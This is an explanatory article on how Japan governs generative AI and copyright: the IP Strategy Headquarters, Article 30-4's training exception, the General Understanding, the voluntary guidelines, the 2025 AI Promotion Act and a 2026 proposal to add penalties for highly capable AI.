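# Japan's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters and the country's light-touch governance of AI

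## The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters and the copyright rule it works with

The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, or IP Headquarters, is a Japanese cabinet body, chaired by the prime minister, that draws up the government's yearly programme on patents, copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property. Since 2023 its work has included the dispute between companies that build generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) and the writers, artists and publishers whose works they use to train it. Japan has handled that dispute, like most of its AI policy, mainly with voluntary guidance. The binding rule is Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which predates the dispute and lets developers copy works for data analysis, including AI training, without asking the owner.

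### A cabinet body that plans and coordinates

The Basic Act on Intellectual Property of December 2002 created the IP Headquarters, which began work in March 2003. Article 24 of the Act's current text, as given in Japanese Law Translation's *Basic Act on Intellectual Property* (2002), places it within the Cabinet. Every minister is a member. According to the IP Headquarters' membership list (2026), the prime minister has four vice heads: the minister for intellectual property strategy, the chief cabinet secretary, and the ministers of education and of economy. Ten outside experts are also members, including people from both sides of the AI dispute, such as Shunsuke Muramatsu, who runs Sony Music Entertainment, and Takahito Tokita, who runs the computer company Fujitsu.

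A secretariat in the Cabinet Office does the daily work. The IP Headquarters' main product is the Intellectual Property Strategic Program, which the Act requires it to publish and to review at least once a year. The program must in principle include targets and dates. Drafting takes most of a year. The IP Headquarters' *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2025* (2025) records that an expert panel called the Conceptualization Committee started work on that edition in October 2024 and that the ministers adopted the text the following June. Groups under the committee covered the content industries, the promotion of Japanese culture abroad and international standards. A separate panel, the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (the IP study group), handles AI.

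The *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2026* (2026) ends each planned measure with the names of the ministries that must carry it out. Patent questions raised by AI go to the Patent Office. The unauthorised imitation of actors' voices goes to seven bodies, including the Ministry of Justice and the Consumer Affairs Agency. According to the IP Headquarters' minutes of 12 June 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced the decision on the programme after a half-hour meeting and told the minister for intellectual property strategy, Kimi Onoda, to put it into effect with the other ministers concerned.

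The IP Headquarters exercises its authority through ministers and has little power outside government. Article 30 of the Basic Act lets it request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public bodies, and, where especially necessary, cooperation from anyone else. It can also publish guidelines and codes. Its secretariat issued two sets in March 2023, one on how companies should govern and report their intellectual property and one for universities. But the Act gives it no power to bind or fine companies, or to decide whether someone has infringed a copyright. The duties that Article 8 places on businesses, also set out in an older translation, *Intellectual Property Basic Act* (2002), are duties to "endeavor". The Headquarters' limits are visible in the programme's targets. The 2025 edition aimed for roughly 100% of Japanese companies to use AI, but a survey for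 that fiscal year put the share at 55.2%.

### Who is responsible for copyright

Copyright law belongs to a different office. The Agency for Cultural Affairs administers the Copyright Act, as Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, explain, and the Cultural Council, an expert body under the Agency, studies how the Act should develop. Only the Diet, Japan's parliament, can amend it. Courts decide who has infringed. (The AI Headquarters, which the AI Promotion Act created in 2025 to steer AI policy as a whole, is a separate cabinet body.)

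In practice the IP Headquarters raises questions that the Agency then works out. In March 2017, well before ChatGPT, one of its expert committees recommended considering copyright exceptions that would make it easier to share training data. *AI-Generated Works and Copyright* (2023), published by the IP Headquarters, traces the 2018 copyright amendment to that recommendation. In June 2023 the IP Headquarters' programme called for clearer views on when AI training unreasonably harms a copyright owner, when AI output infringes, and when a person's contribution to AI output is enough to earn copyright. A subcommittee of the Cultural Council took up these questions the next month. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor who sat on the subcommittee, reports in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* that the process included seven meetings, drew 24,938 public comments, and led to a final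 document on 15 March 2024.

### Article 30-4, step by step

In 2009 Japan introduced a copyright exception for computer analysis of works and, according to Ueno, was the first country to do so. The 2018 amendment, in force since 1 January 2019, replaced it with a broader exception. The drafters considered and rejected an open clause modelled on American fair use, under which courts weigh each use on its merits. Instead, they sorted uses by how much each harms the copyright owner, and wrote the most flexible provision, Article 30-4, for uses that normally do no harm.

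Loading a picture into a training set reproduces it, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission even if nobody outside the company sees the copy. Article 30-4 lifts that requirement, to the extent necessary, where the purpose is neither to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work nor to let someone else enjoy them.

The Cultural Council's *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* (2024) ties "enjoyment" to satisfying a viewer's intellectual or emotional wants by reading, watching or listening. People pay for that satisfaction, so copying that serves no such purpose takes no sale from the copyright owner. One of the document's examples is a manufacturer that copies paintings to develop a paper suited to reproductions. The manufacturer makes the copies to learn about the paper. Both the developer's stated purpose and the outward circumstances of the use count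 in deciding whether a use is for enjoyment.

One of the cases the article names is data analysis, which it defines as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works. AI training fits this definition, and the article applies to businesses and universities alike. Copyright owners cannot opt out, whereas in the European Union they can opt out of commercial analysis. The article also does not require the developer to have had lawful access to the work. Ueno has called Japan a "Paradise for Machine learning", though he adds that the article covers only training and does not permit infringement in a model's output.

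The exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", judged by the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. Everyone accepts that this limit covers a database that its owner sells in a form ready for analysis, because copying it for analysis without paying destroys the market it exists for. How far the limit extends beyond such databases is disputed.

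### What the General Understanding adds

The subcommittee's most important step on training was to conclude that Article 30-4 does not apply at all if a developer has any purpose of enjoyment alongside analysis. The leading example is a developer who fine-tunes a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of data, and intends it to output all or part of the original expression in that data. Hoping that people will like the model's pictures does not count as a purpose of enjoyment, because the purpose must be for someone to enjoy the works used in training.

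Some Japanese lawyers disagree, arguing that data analysis should always qualify because the statute lists it as an example of use without enjoyment. Ueno finds the subcommittee's position understandable because the same 2018 amendment created Article 47-5 for analysis that ends in showing small parts of the original. That article would be largely redundant if Article 30-4 already covered such analysis.

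A developer's purpose is harder to prove than to define. Output that overlaps with a training work does not ordinarily show that the developer intended the overlap, but overlap that happens "remarkably frequently" can be one factor suggesting intent. The word "remarkably" was added because Ueno objected to an earlier draft. He thought that without it, businesses might feel they had to prevent even frequent overlap before they could rely on the exception.

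The subcommittee openly disagreed about a model that floods the market with work in one artist's style. Its main view was that lost demand does not trigger the limit on unreasonable prejudice so long as the outputs share no original expression with the artist's work. The text also records "a certain number" of opposing opinions, the only dissent that appears in the body of the document rather than in a footnote. Ueno sides with the main view. Copyright does not protect style, so he doubts that losing demand to work in the same style can be an unreasonable harm to a copyright owner. He compares this to reverse engineering of software, which Article 30-4 plainly allows even though a rival program built on the same unprotected algorithms can take sales from the first. His reading seems to follow the logic of the statute, but he was a party to the argument, and a court could still prefer the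 minority view.

For AI output, the subcommittee kept the ordinary two-part test for infringement. The output must be similar to the earlier work, meaning that a person can directly perceive in it the essential features of the earlier work's expression. Shared facts, ideas or style do not count. The output must also rely on the earlier work ("dependence" in English translations), so someone who independently creates the same picture does not infringe.

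Reliance is hard to judge when AI is involved, because the user may never have heard of the work that the model learned from. The IP Headquarters' committee had recognised this problem in 2017. If reliance never held for AI, people could use a model to copy works without infringing, but if it always held, the defence of independent creation would shrink. In 2024 the subcommittee said that reliance is generally presumed when the model learned from a work and the output resembles it, even if the user knew nothing about the work. The user can still try to rebut the presumption by showing that technical safeguards keep the model from producing the expression it learned from, though nobody has yet settled what evidence that would take.

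### An illustrator's pictures

Suppose a developer copies 10,000 illustrations by many artists from public websites and trains an image model on them, aiming to extract statistical patterns across the whole set and not to reproduce any particular picture. Article 30-4 probably covers this copying for training, even if some of the artists have posted notices refusing AI training. It probably would not if the illustrations made up a database on sale for AI training and the developer copied it without permission.

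The developer then fine-tunes the model on sixty pictures by one of those artists, so that it will reproduce that artist's characters and compositions. Because the purpose now includes delivering the artist's expression to an audience, the exception probably does not apply. Unless another exception does, the developer needs a licence for those sixty copies. *Key Points of the General Understanding on AI and Copyright* says more broadly that fine-tuning on a single creator's works can in some cases amount to a purpose of enjoying the creative expression those works share. Infringement by the model's output is a separate question. If a user later generates a picture in which one of the artist's compositions is recognisable, the picture is similar to the artist's work, the law presumes reliance, and the user may be an infringer too.

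If the developer instead wants only the thin lines, washed-out colours and melancholy mood, these are matters of style, which copyright treats as an idea. The subcommittee says ideas should stay free because owning them would restrict other people's expression and scholarship, and because culture gains when many people can turn the same idea into different works. A new picture that shares only the style therefore does not infringe copyright. On the subcommittee's main view, the fine-tuning is also lawful, no matter how many commissions the artist loses. The harder cases are those in between, where sixty pictures share something more concrete than a mood, and a judge would have to look at the pictures to decide.

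### Soft law and the demands of rights holders

Article 30-4 is binding law that a court can enforce. Soft law means official rules that state what the government expects but carry no legal force or penalty. The General Understanding and the copyright part of the IP study group's interim report (2024) are both soft law about a binding rule.

The subcommittee did not claim more because copyright governs rights between private parties, so its meaning is for judges to settle case by case, not for an agency to set as it might for a licensing regime. Meiji University's *Opinion on the Draft General Understanding* (2024) argued that even the draft went too far by offering detailed answers to disputes that had not yet arisen. Companies tend to like the approach. The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA, 2026) told the Cabinet Office that guidelines suit a fast-changing technology better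 than rigid hard law. Court rulings may come from pending copyright suits against the AI search company Perplexity, one by the Yomiuri newspaper group and another by the Asahi and the Nikkei, which are listed in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

Article 30-4 weakens rights holders' bargaining position by removing their ability to refuse. A developer that needs no permission has little reason to buy it, and Chambers found few publicly known licences for AI training content and no established market. The database rule offers some leverage. A newspaper that sells its archive through a paid data feed may be able to object when a developer scrapes the public site to avoid the fee. But the rule protects only the database, not the individual articles, and only if the selection or arrangement of the database is creative. It offers little to an illustrator with a portfolio page.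 Ueno worries that the Agency misled people on this point, because its July 2024 checklist suggests that owners can legally prevent unauthorised training by selling their works as a dataset. *Progress on the Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2025* (Cabinet Office, 2026) counts the checklist among the Agency's efforts to explain the rules.

Copyright owners' remaining claims depend on facts that the developer holds, such as whether a picture was in the training data, whether someone fine-tuned the model on one artist's work, and whether the developer knowingly collected data from a pirate site. Knowingly using a pirate site raises the developer's risk of liability for infringing output. Owners who cannot find out these facts will struggle to bring a case, so transparency matters a great deal to them when they cannot forbid the training itself.

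In June 2026, Muramatsu asked the IP Headquarters for transparency about outputs and training data, and for proper payment to creators. CPRA, the body that manages performers' rights, had called in its *Opinion on the Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2026* (2025) for a study of protection suited to AI and for fair payment when performances appear online. In his written statement to the June meeting, Tokita said he wanted any disclosure code to work for rights holders, but he also wanted the government to check that it would not make Japanese AI companies less competitive.

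The programme adopted that day leaves Article 30-4 unchanged. It promises a code on transparency, which became the Principles-Code. Jiji Press' *Japan to Draw Up Rules to Protect Intellectual Property in AI Age* (2026) reported that the programme also promises frameworks to compensate rights holders. The concrete measure on payment is a multi-year project in which the Agency for Cultural Affairs will test ways for creators in several fields to supply their works as data for a fee.

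## Voluntary guidance on AI from 2023

Japan had no law on AI until 2025. For the two years before that, the government relied on soft law: an expert council's paper, a G7 code, guidelines for business from two ministries, and the IP Headquarters' own programmes and reports. All of these deal with intellectual property, often briefly, and none changes what Article 30-4 allows.

### The AI Strategy Council

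Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, on 9 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Jiji Press reported that the chatbot's rapid spread had raised concerns about privacy, copyright infringement and false information. According to the AI Strategy Council's minutes (2023), the council first met on 11 May, for forty minutes. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. The other seven members included a lawyer, the head of Sony's research company and Yohei Sadoshima, whose agency Cork represents manga artists and novelists.

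The council could only advise. It sat under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a committee of all the ministers, headed by the chief cabinet secretary (AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI legislation, 2025). It worked with a team of officials from across the ministries, led by Kishida's aide Hideki Murai. An official from the IP Headquarters' secretariat attended from the team's first meeting in April (AI Strategy Team, 2023).

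The council finished its *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* (2023) on 26 May, fifteen days after it first met. Its members listed seven risks, with copyright infringement sixth, between the use of AI in schools and unemployment. They feared that generative AI would produce too many infringing imitations for individual copyright owners to pursue, but also noted that AI was making video production more efficient. They recommended first explaining the existing law carefully, then having experts work through three open questions about AI training and output, but did not say which ministry should do this.

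In a separate passage on transparency, the members asked developers to disclose more about their systems, including the data used to train them. They suggested that the government might press the largest developers directly. They argued that disclosure would let users choose a suitable system and deal with problems more easily, but did not mention that copyright owners need the same information.

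Two weeks later, the IP Headquarters' *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2023* (2023) assigned the council's three copyright questions to the Cabinet Office and the education ministry, which includes the Agency for Cultural Affairs. The Agency's work led to the General Understanding, and the Cabinet Office's work led to the IP study group. The programme committed them to examine "necessary measures" but did not specify any.

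In a single forty-minute meeting on 8 September 2023, the council covered a report on the G7 talks, an outline of the new guidelines for business, and the next steps on intellectual property, according to its minutes.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit on 20 May, G7 leaders told their ministers to start talks on generative AI, which became the Hiroshima AI Process. They named the protection of intellectual property, including copyright, as a possible topic. Officials held their first working meeting on 30 May, according to Lincoln Daily News' *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*. On 30 October the leaders published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. By December the G7 had added principles for everyone involved with AI, including users.

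The code is voluntary and lists eleven actions, such as testing a model for risks before release and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The last action is for developers to implement "appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property". The explanatory text encourages them to adopt safeguards that respect copyright, among other rights.

The word "appropriate" in the code is vague, probably because the G7 members' rules on AI training differ too much for them to agree on anything stricter. A developer that copies an illustrator's pictures in Japan under Article 30-4 can fairly claim to follow the code's guidance on respecting copyright. The IP study group's interim report notes that a United Nations resolution of March 2024 reused many elements of the Hiroshima texts and also encouraged safeguards for intellectual property.

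In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme for developers to report how they apply the code. Twenty organisations, several of them Japanese, reported in the first round. Outsiders can compare the companies' answers, but these are self-reported, and an artist cannot use them to find out whether a particular picture was in a training set.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

Japan's communications ministry and economy ministry issued the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. They combined their earlier guidelines after the AI Strategy Council called for them to be updated for generative AI. A timeline from the Washington think tank CSIS (2025) lists the communications ministry's draft guidelines on AI research (2017) and its guidelines on AI use (2019), followed by the economy ministry's governance guidelines (2022).

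The guidelines divide businesses into developers, which build and train models; providers, which turn models into services; and business users. A newspaper that subscribes to an AI tool for drafting headlines is a business user. If it offers its readers a chatbot built on another company's model, it is also a provider. The council had proposed much the same division in May 2023, reasoning that companies would invest more readily if each knew which risks it had to handle.

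For advanced AI, the ministries incorporated the Hiroshima principles and asked developers to follow the code of conduct, so Japan's own guidelines now include the G7's request on intellectual property. The ministries also asked developers to collect training data properly and to follow the law when handling material that raises intellectual property issues. For most training that law is Article 30-4, so this request adds little to what developers already had to do.

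Other documents cover copyright in detail. In a late 2024 chart of government guidance, the IP Headquarters' secretariat labels the business guidelines the unified guidance on AI governance and lists the General Understanding and the interim report separately, under intellectual property. The ministries had published version 1.01 of the guidelines by then, and version 1.2 followed in March 2026.

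### Law, technology and contracts

The IP study group met seven times between 4 October 2023 and 22 April 2024. Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo chaired the group, whose thirteen members included AI researchers, people from AI and content companies, legal scholars and practising lawyers. According to the secretariat's outline of the interim report, the group heard from JASRAC, which collects royalties for songwriters, the newspaper publishers' association, Microsoft's Japanese arm and the game company Level-5. It also invited public comments, and the software industry group BSA (2023) responded by asking that copyright law keep encouraging AI development.

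One member objected to the word "balance" in the panel's aims, according to the secretariat's summary of opinions from the first two meetings. That member wanted the goal to be industrial competitiveness, with both AI progress and suitable protection of intellectual property serving it.

The group published its interim report on 28 May 2024. Its central claim is that law, technology and contracts each protect creators only partly, so creators and AI companies need to combine all three. For example, an illustrator cannot use copyright to stop a model imitating her style, but she can put her portfolio behind a password. Using a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) to get round the password may break the law against unauthorised computer access, which carries criminal penalties. The password also gives developers more reason to pay for the pictures.

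Passwords also keep out the public, which is a problem for artists looking for commissions. A milder technical measure is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Crawlers obey it by custom, and some ignore it. The study group also acknowledged that the site operator, who controls the file, is often not the artist, and that the file does not cover copies of a picture reposted on other sites.

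The group's best example of using contracts is the photo agency Amana Images, which planned to supply its photographs of Japan to Bria AI, an Israeli company, as extra training data. Bria's system can identify the 100 to 300 training images that contributed most to each picture it generates, and Amana would pay part of its income to the photographers who took those images. But few systems can do this. The group found that in general only a model's developer might be able to trace output to training data, and that ways of doing so were still being researched.

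The group considered a general scheme to pay creators when their works are used to train AI, but decided against it. It reasoned that compulsory payment would be hard to justify in theory, because Article 30-4 is meant for uses that normally do no harm, and hard to run, because it would mean identifying the owners of an enormous number of works. The practical objection is serious, but the theoretical one is weaker because it assumes that training is normally harmless, which many creators dispute.

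The group therefore left payment to voluntary deals. It noted that a developer can agree to pay even when the law lets it train for free, perhaps to get better data. The Japan News' *Government panel in Japan to urge protections for intellectual property* (2024) reported that creators could "demand compensation" by contract. Creators can ask for payment, but developers don't have to agree to it, and the group acknowledged that creators may have less bargaining power than AI companies.

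### Designs, trademarks and trade secrets

The study group also covered laws that the Cultural Council's subcommittee had not addressed. It found that most of them do not apply to AI training, but that they apply to AI output much as they would to anything else.

| Law | Training on protected material | Output that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Design Act | Does not infringe | Commercial use infringes if the product and its appearance are the same or similar |
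| Trademark Act | Does not infringe | Use infringes if the mark and the goods or services are the same or similar |
| Unfair competition: well-known names, logos and packaging | Outside the rules | Unlawful if it confuses customers; for famous ones, confusion is unnecessary |
| Unfair competition: product shapes | Outside the rules | Unlawful to sell a substantially identical shape that relies on the original |
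| Unfair competition: trade secrets and restricted data | Unlawful if the developer obtains or uses them improperly | Can be unlawful if the output contains the secret or the data |

Unlike copyright owners, owners of registered designs and trademarks do not have to prove reliance on the original. A company that sells an AI-designed chair closely resembling a registered design infringes even if neither the company nor the AI system had encountered that design. This helps manufacturers and brand owners more than illustrators, who seldom register anything.

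The rules on restricted data cover large electronic collections that a business supplies only to particular customers and protects with access controls. They apply to AI training as they do to any other use, but they may give publishers only limited protection. The study group thought that single newspaper articles would usually be too small to qualify, and that an archive loses protection if someone else publishes the same data openly.

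General tort law may also offer a remedy where intellectual property law gives no protection. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court held a company liable for copying headlines from the Yomiuri newspaper's website and distributing them commercially while the news was fresh. Liability did not require copyright infringement, because the Yomiuri's work in producing the headlines had created an interest that deserved protection. In 2011, in a case about North Korean films, the Supreme Court ruled that using works outside the Copyright Act's protection is not normally a tort. Lawyers disagree about how broadly that decision applies, because it concerned which countries' works Japan protects, not whether something counts as a work. The study group took no position, so a claim over copied labour or style is still possible but looks risky.

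### Advice for rights holders

On the day the interim report came out, Jiji Press reported that the government would incorporate the report's views into the IP Headquarters' 2024 programme, due in early June. In November the secretariat published a guide for rights holders that restates the report from their perspective. The guide states that training on their work without permission is, in principle, not an infringement.

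The guide's advice depends on what the owner wants. It recommends that owners willing to supply their work prepare a dataset, sell it under contract, and use robots.txt or passwords to block everyone else. The secretariat adds that developers have more reason to sign a contract if the data is on sale. That advice is based on the database rule, and Ueno's criticism of the Agency's checklist also applies to it.

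Owners who don't want their work used to train AI can post on platforms whose terms forbid it, use the same technical barriers, or build and sell their own model. They can also add noise to their pictures with tools such as the University of Chicago's Glaze, which makes a model misread an artist's style. The secretariat warns, however, that using these tools maliciously to disrupt an AI company's business could be a crime.

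The guide calls these steps "opting out", which a footnote defines as asking for data to be left out of training and distinguishes from the European right to reserve one's works. The guide also mentions civil claims against developers that breach a platform's terms. Those terms usually bind the platform and its users, so an artist who does not run the site may struggle to enforce them.

### Guidance without new rights

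Many creators had wanted stronger measures from the start. In March 2023 the office of Taro Yamada, a member of the Diet, published a collection of complaints about AI image generators. One illustrator was angry that companies were making money from the work of tens of thousands of artists without paying them. Another called the copyright rules in force since 2019 vague and inadequate and asked for legislation. The guidance of the next two years made the rules less vague, but it gave creators no right to refuse the use of their work for training or to be paid for it, and no new way to enforce the rights they had.

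Speed was one good reason for the government to choose guidance. The AI Strategy Council produced its paper in about two weeks, and the business guidelines appeared less than a year later. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, but the EU did not adopt it until May 2024, and most of it was not due to apply until 2026. Unlike the Japanese documents, however, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs.

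The argument from international consistency is less clear-cut. The council wanted Japan's rules to work alongside other countries', and one member of the IP study group noted that game and film companies, which release their work worldwide, worry about consistency with Europe and the United States. Following the G7 code achieved consistency on general principles. But the main foreign systems already differed on training data, and a Japanese studio that sells in Europe has to consider European law regardless of Japan's guidance.

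The council also worried about Japan's weakness in AI. It noted that few Japanese organisations had built large generative models and that the country's deficit in digital services, by some estimates already 4 trillion yen, could grow. This is a reasonable argument against heavy approval procedures for new models, but a much less convincing one against requiring developers to tell an illustrator whether a model learned from her pictures. Article 30-4 also covers foreign companies that train in Japan, so sparing developers from such duties helps Japanese companies' larger competitors too.

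Some people who wrote to the IP study group asked for a right to have their work removed from finished models. The group replied that removal generally means retraining the model without the work, and that it was not clear whether AI companies should have to bear that cost. It also acknowledged that nobody outside a company can see what a model was trained on unless the developer chooses to reveal it. By February 2025 the AI Strategy Council was recommending legislation alongside guidelines, but an illustrator who suspected that a developer had used her pictures still had to rely on the developer to tell her.

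## The AI Promotion Act and the proposal to add penalties

In May 2025 the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, Japan's first law on AI. It contains no penalties. Eighteen months later the government proposed adding penalties for companies that offer the most capable systems. Neither the Act nor the proposal changes Article 30-4, but the Act gave the government a legal basis for questioning AI companies, including about copyright. Some companies did not cooperate, which became one of the arguments for penalties.

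### The choice against regulation

Binding rules had supporters in Tokyo before the Act existed. In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted legal duties for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. In *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI*, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024) observed that Europe, the United States and China were all moving to regulate such models by law, while the Hiroshima AI Process left each country to decide how to make companies follow its guidelines. They also noted that the foreign rules differed widely. The EU's negotiators had agreed on fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the American executive order of 2023 directly bound only federal agencies.

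Two months later, the Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team proposed a milder approach. The party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) put voluntary action first, supported by soft law and as little binding law as possible. In the subtitle, the party promised to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world.

The government gave the question to the AI System Study Group, which it set up under the AI Strategy Council in July 2024. The group met seven times and heard from fifteen researchers, companies and others. Its public consultation drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 of them from individuals. The council and the group issued their interim report on 4 February 2025, the day of a half-hour joint meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes (2025).

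In the report, the AI Strategy Council and its study group compared laws with guidelines. A law with penalties lets the state compel companies, but it may hold back the industry, and it takes time to write because legislators must define exactly what it forbids. Officials can revise guidelines quickly and with less harm to innovation, but they have to rely on companies to follow them. The members recommended combining the two and restricting companies by law only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work. They added that even a law without penalties could influence companies by stating their duties.

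They also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new rules might make them too hesitant about research and new services. This is plausible, but it has little bearing on foreign companies, which, as the members noted, supply most of the generative AI used in Japan. The members also cited a survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought current rules made it safe to use.

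The members proposed no new copyright law. They listed the risks of AI alongside the existing laws that covered them, and matched copyright infringement with the Copyright Act and the General Understanding. The only risk they found no law for was that people would lose control of an AI as capable as a human across most tasks.

The members did recommend a law to help the government find out what AI companies were doing, because officials could not study risks without information from them. Under this law, the government could ask domestic and foreign companies to cooperate. To protect trade secrets, the members also advised limiting information-sharing between developers, providers and users to what was truly necessary.

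### The Act, article by article

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025. It took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. Most of its articles require the government to promote AI, for example by training specialists and, under Article 12, by helping developers share computing facilities and datasets.

Article 7 requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI products and services to "cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act, but they face no fine if they don't. In Japanese Law Translation's English version, this duty is firmer than the one on universities and the public, who only have to "endeavor" to cooperate.

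Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, which in practice are mainly the Hiroshima principles. Companies follow the guidelines voluntarily.

Article 16 is the government's main tool for dealing with individual companies. It directs officials to collect information on AI trends, to analyse infringements of people's rights and interests by AI that was developed or used for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods, and to consider countermeasures. They can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The Act does not define those measures, but it does not let officials order a company to change a product.

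Article 18 requires a Basic Plan for AI, which the Cabinet must approve. Articles 19 to 28 set up the AI Headquarters to draft the plan and coordinate AI policy. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of domestic and foreign developments, and to take any measures it finds necessary. That review led to the proposal of November 2026.

Article 3(4), one of the Act's basic principles, lists copyright infringement, crime and leaks of personal information as harms that improper development or use of AI could make more likely. For that reason, the government must take measures such as ensuring transparency in how companies develop and use AI. An artist cannot sue under this principle or use it to demand a list of training data, but it gives officials a reason to treat transparency about training as part of AI policy. The Principles-Code later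 invoked the spirit of the Act.

### Two headquarters with the same ministers

The prime minister chairs both the AI Headquarters and the IP Headquarters, every minister belongs to both, and the chief cabinet secretary is a deputy in each. Outside experts are full members of the IP Headquarters, but the AI Headquarters consists only of ministers, and a separate panel of experts advises it.

That panel is largely a continuation of the AI Strategy Council. Yutaka Matsuo chaired the council and chairs the panel. All seven council members at the February 2025 meeting, including the manga agent Yohei Sadoshima, also appear in the panel's minutes of 4 November 2025. Other members come from Sony, the AI developer Sakana AI and the AI Safety Institute, the government-backed body that evaluates AI models.

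The two headquarters also shared a minister for a time. In October 2025, Minoru Kiuchi was responsible for both intellectual property and AI strategy. Kimi Onoda, the minister who received the 2026 intellectual property programme, held the AI portfolio in November 2025. By November 2026, the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, held it. Article 20 makes the AI Headquarters responsible for coordinating important AI measures, which could include copyright, but the government has left the detailed work to the IP Headquarters and the Agency for Cultural Affairs.

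The AI Headquarters' own documents reflect this division of labour. The government adopted the first Basic Plan in December 2025. A one-page Cabinet Office outline of the draft plan lists four policies: using AI, building it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it. The outline does not mention intellectual property. On 19 December Prime Minister Takaichi told Onoda to add investment targets, reforms of the rules, training and a data strategy to the plan by the following summer. A Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026 divided the revision, which followed in July, into six themes. Intellectual property was not one of them, though a data strategy has to address who may use which data.

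The guidelines under Article 13, also from December 2025, address the subject more directly. According to the Cabinet Office's outline of the draft guidelines, developers and other businesses should be transparent enough to build trust with the people their work affects, and should show consideration for them because data is the foundation of AI innovation. Those people could reasonably include an illustrator whose pictures are in a training set. But the outline describes the guidelines as a way to encourage voluntary effort, and showing consideration is much less than getting permission or paying.

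### Sora 2 and the anime characters

A copyright dispute tested the government's new position within weeks. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, and users soon shared clips of recognisable characters from Japanese anime and games. On 10 October Kiuchi told reporters that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to do anything that could infringe copyright. The request came from the IP Headquarters' secretariat and was not binding. Masaaki Taira, then the digital minister, hoped OpenAI would act voluntarily and raised the possibility of using the AI Promotion Act if it did not.

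OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 3 October, a week before Kiuchi's announcement, to give rights holders more control over the use of their characters, so it is hard to tell how much the Japanese request achieved. Rights holders were not satisfied, and at the end of October CODA, a trade group that fights piracy of Japanese content abroad, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. It argued that when a model's output reproduces particular works, the copying during training may itself infringe copyright.

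Under the General Understanding, that argument would depend largely on whether OpenAI intended Sora 2 to reproduce those works. OpenAI may also have trained the model abroad, where Japanese copyright law may not apply. A Japanese studio could more easily challenge output that users in Japan generate and share.

Under Article 16, officials could have asked OpenAI which works Sora 2 was trained on and how its filters handled well-known characters, then offered guidance based on the answers. Article 7 would have obliged OpenAI to cooperate, but officials could not have fined it for refusing. Even with full answers, they could not have ordered OpenAI to block a character or pay a studio, so the studio would still have had to go to court for either remedy.

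### The proposal of November 2026

In October 2026 the government set up a working group under the AI Headquarters' expert panel to review the law. Joji Shishido, a University of Tokyo professor, chairs the seven-member group. Three members, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, had helped write the ruling party's 2024 draft. According to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review* (2026), the group first met on 28 October, and Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that a simple choice between tightening and loosening regulation was no longer enough.

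Some members at that meeting thought Article 16 worked only in part. Information-gathering under it is voluntary, and its provision on analysing cases assumes that someone's rights have already been infringed, which is late if the danger is a large cyberattack. One member suggested it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Others warned against using AI legislation to deal with every risk, since data protection law and industry-specific rules already covered many of them.

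The officials supporting the group turned these views into a grid that sorted AI systems by whether they exceeded a certain level of capability, and risks by whether they were among a few specified ones. They saw a strong need for binding AI rules only where a system above that level posed one of the specified risks, and left everything else to existing laws and guidelines.

In the draft outline it circulated on 18 November, the group identified the risks as misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that could seriously disrupt society. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Draft Outline of the AI Act Review* (2026) reports that the group considered it wrong to regulate AI development or use as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI.

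The proposal would change the government's powers over providers of highly capable AI as follows.

| Matter | AI Promotion Act in force | Proposal for highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Voluntary guidelines | Legal duty to take them |
| Serious harm | No duty to report | Duty to report it to the government |
| Government inquiries | Duty to cooperate, without penalty | Duty to report on request, with a penalty for refusal |
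| Inadequate measures | Guidance and advice | Recommendation, then an order, with a penalty for defying the order |

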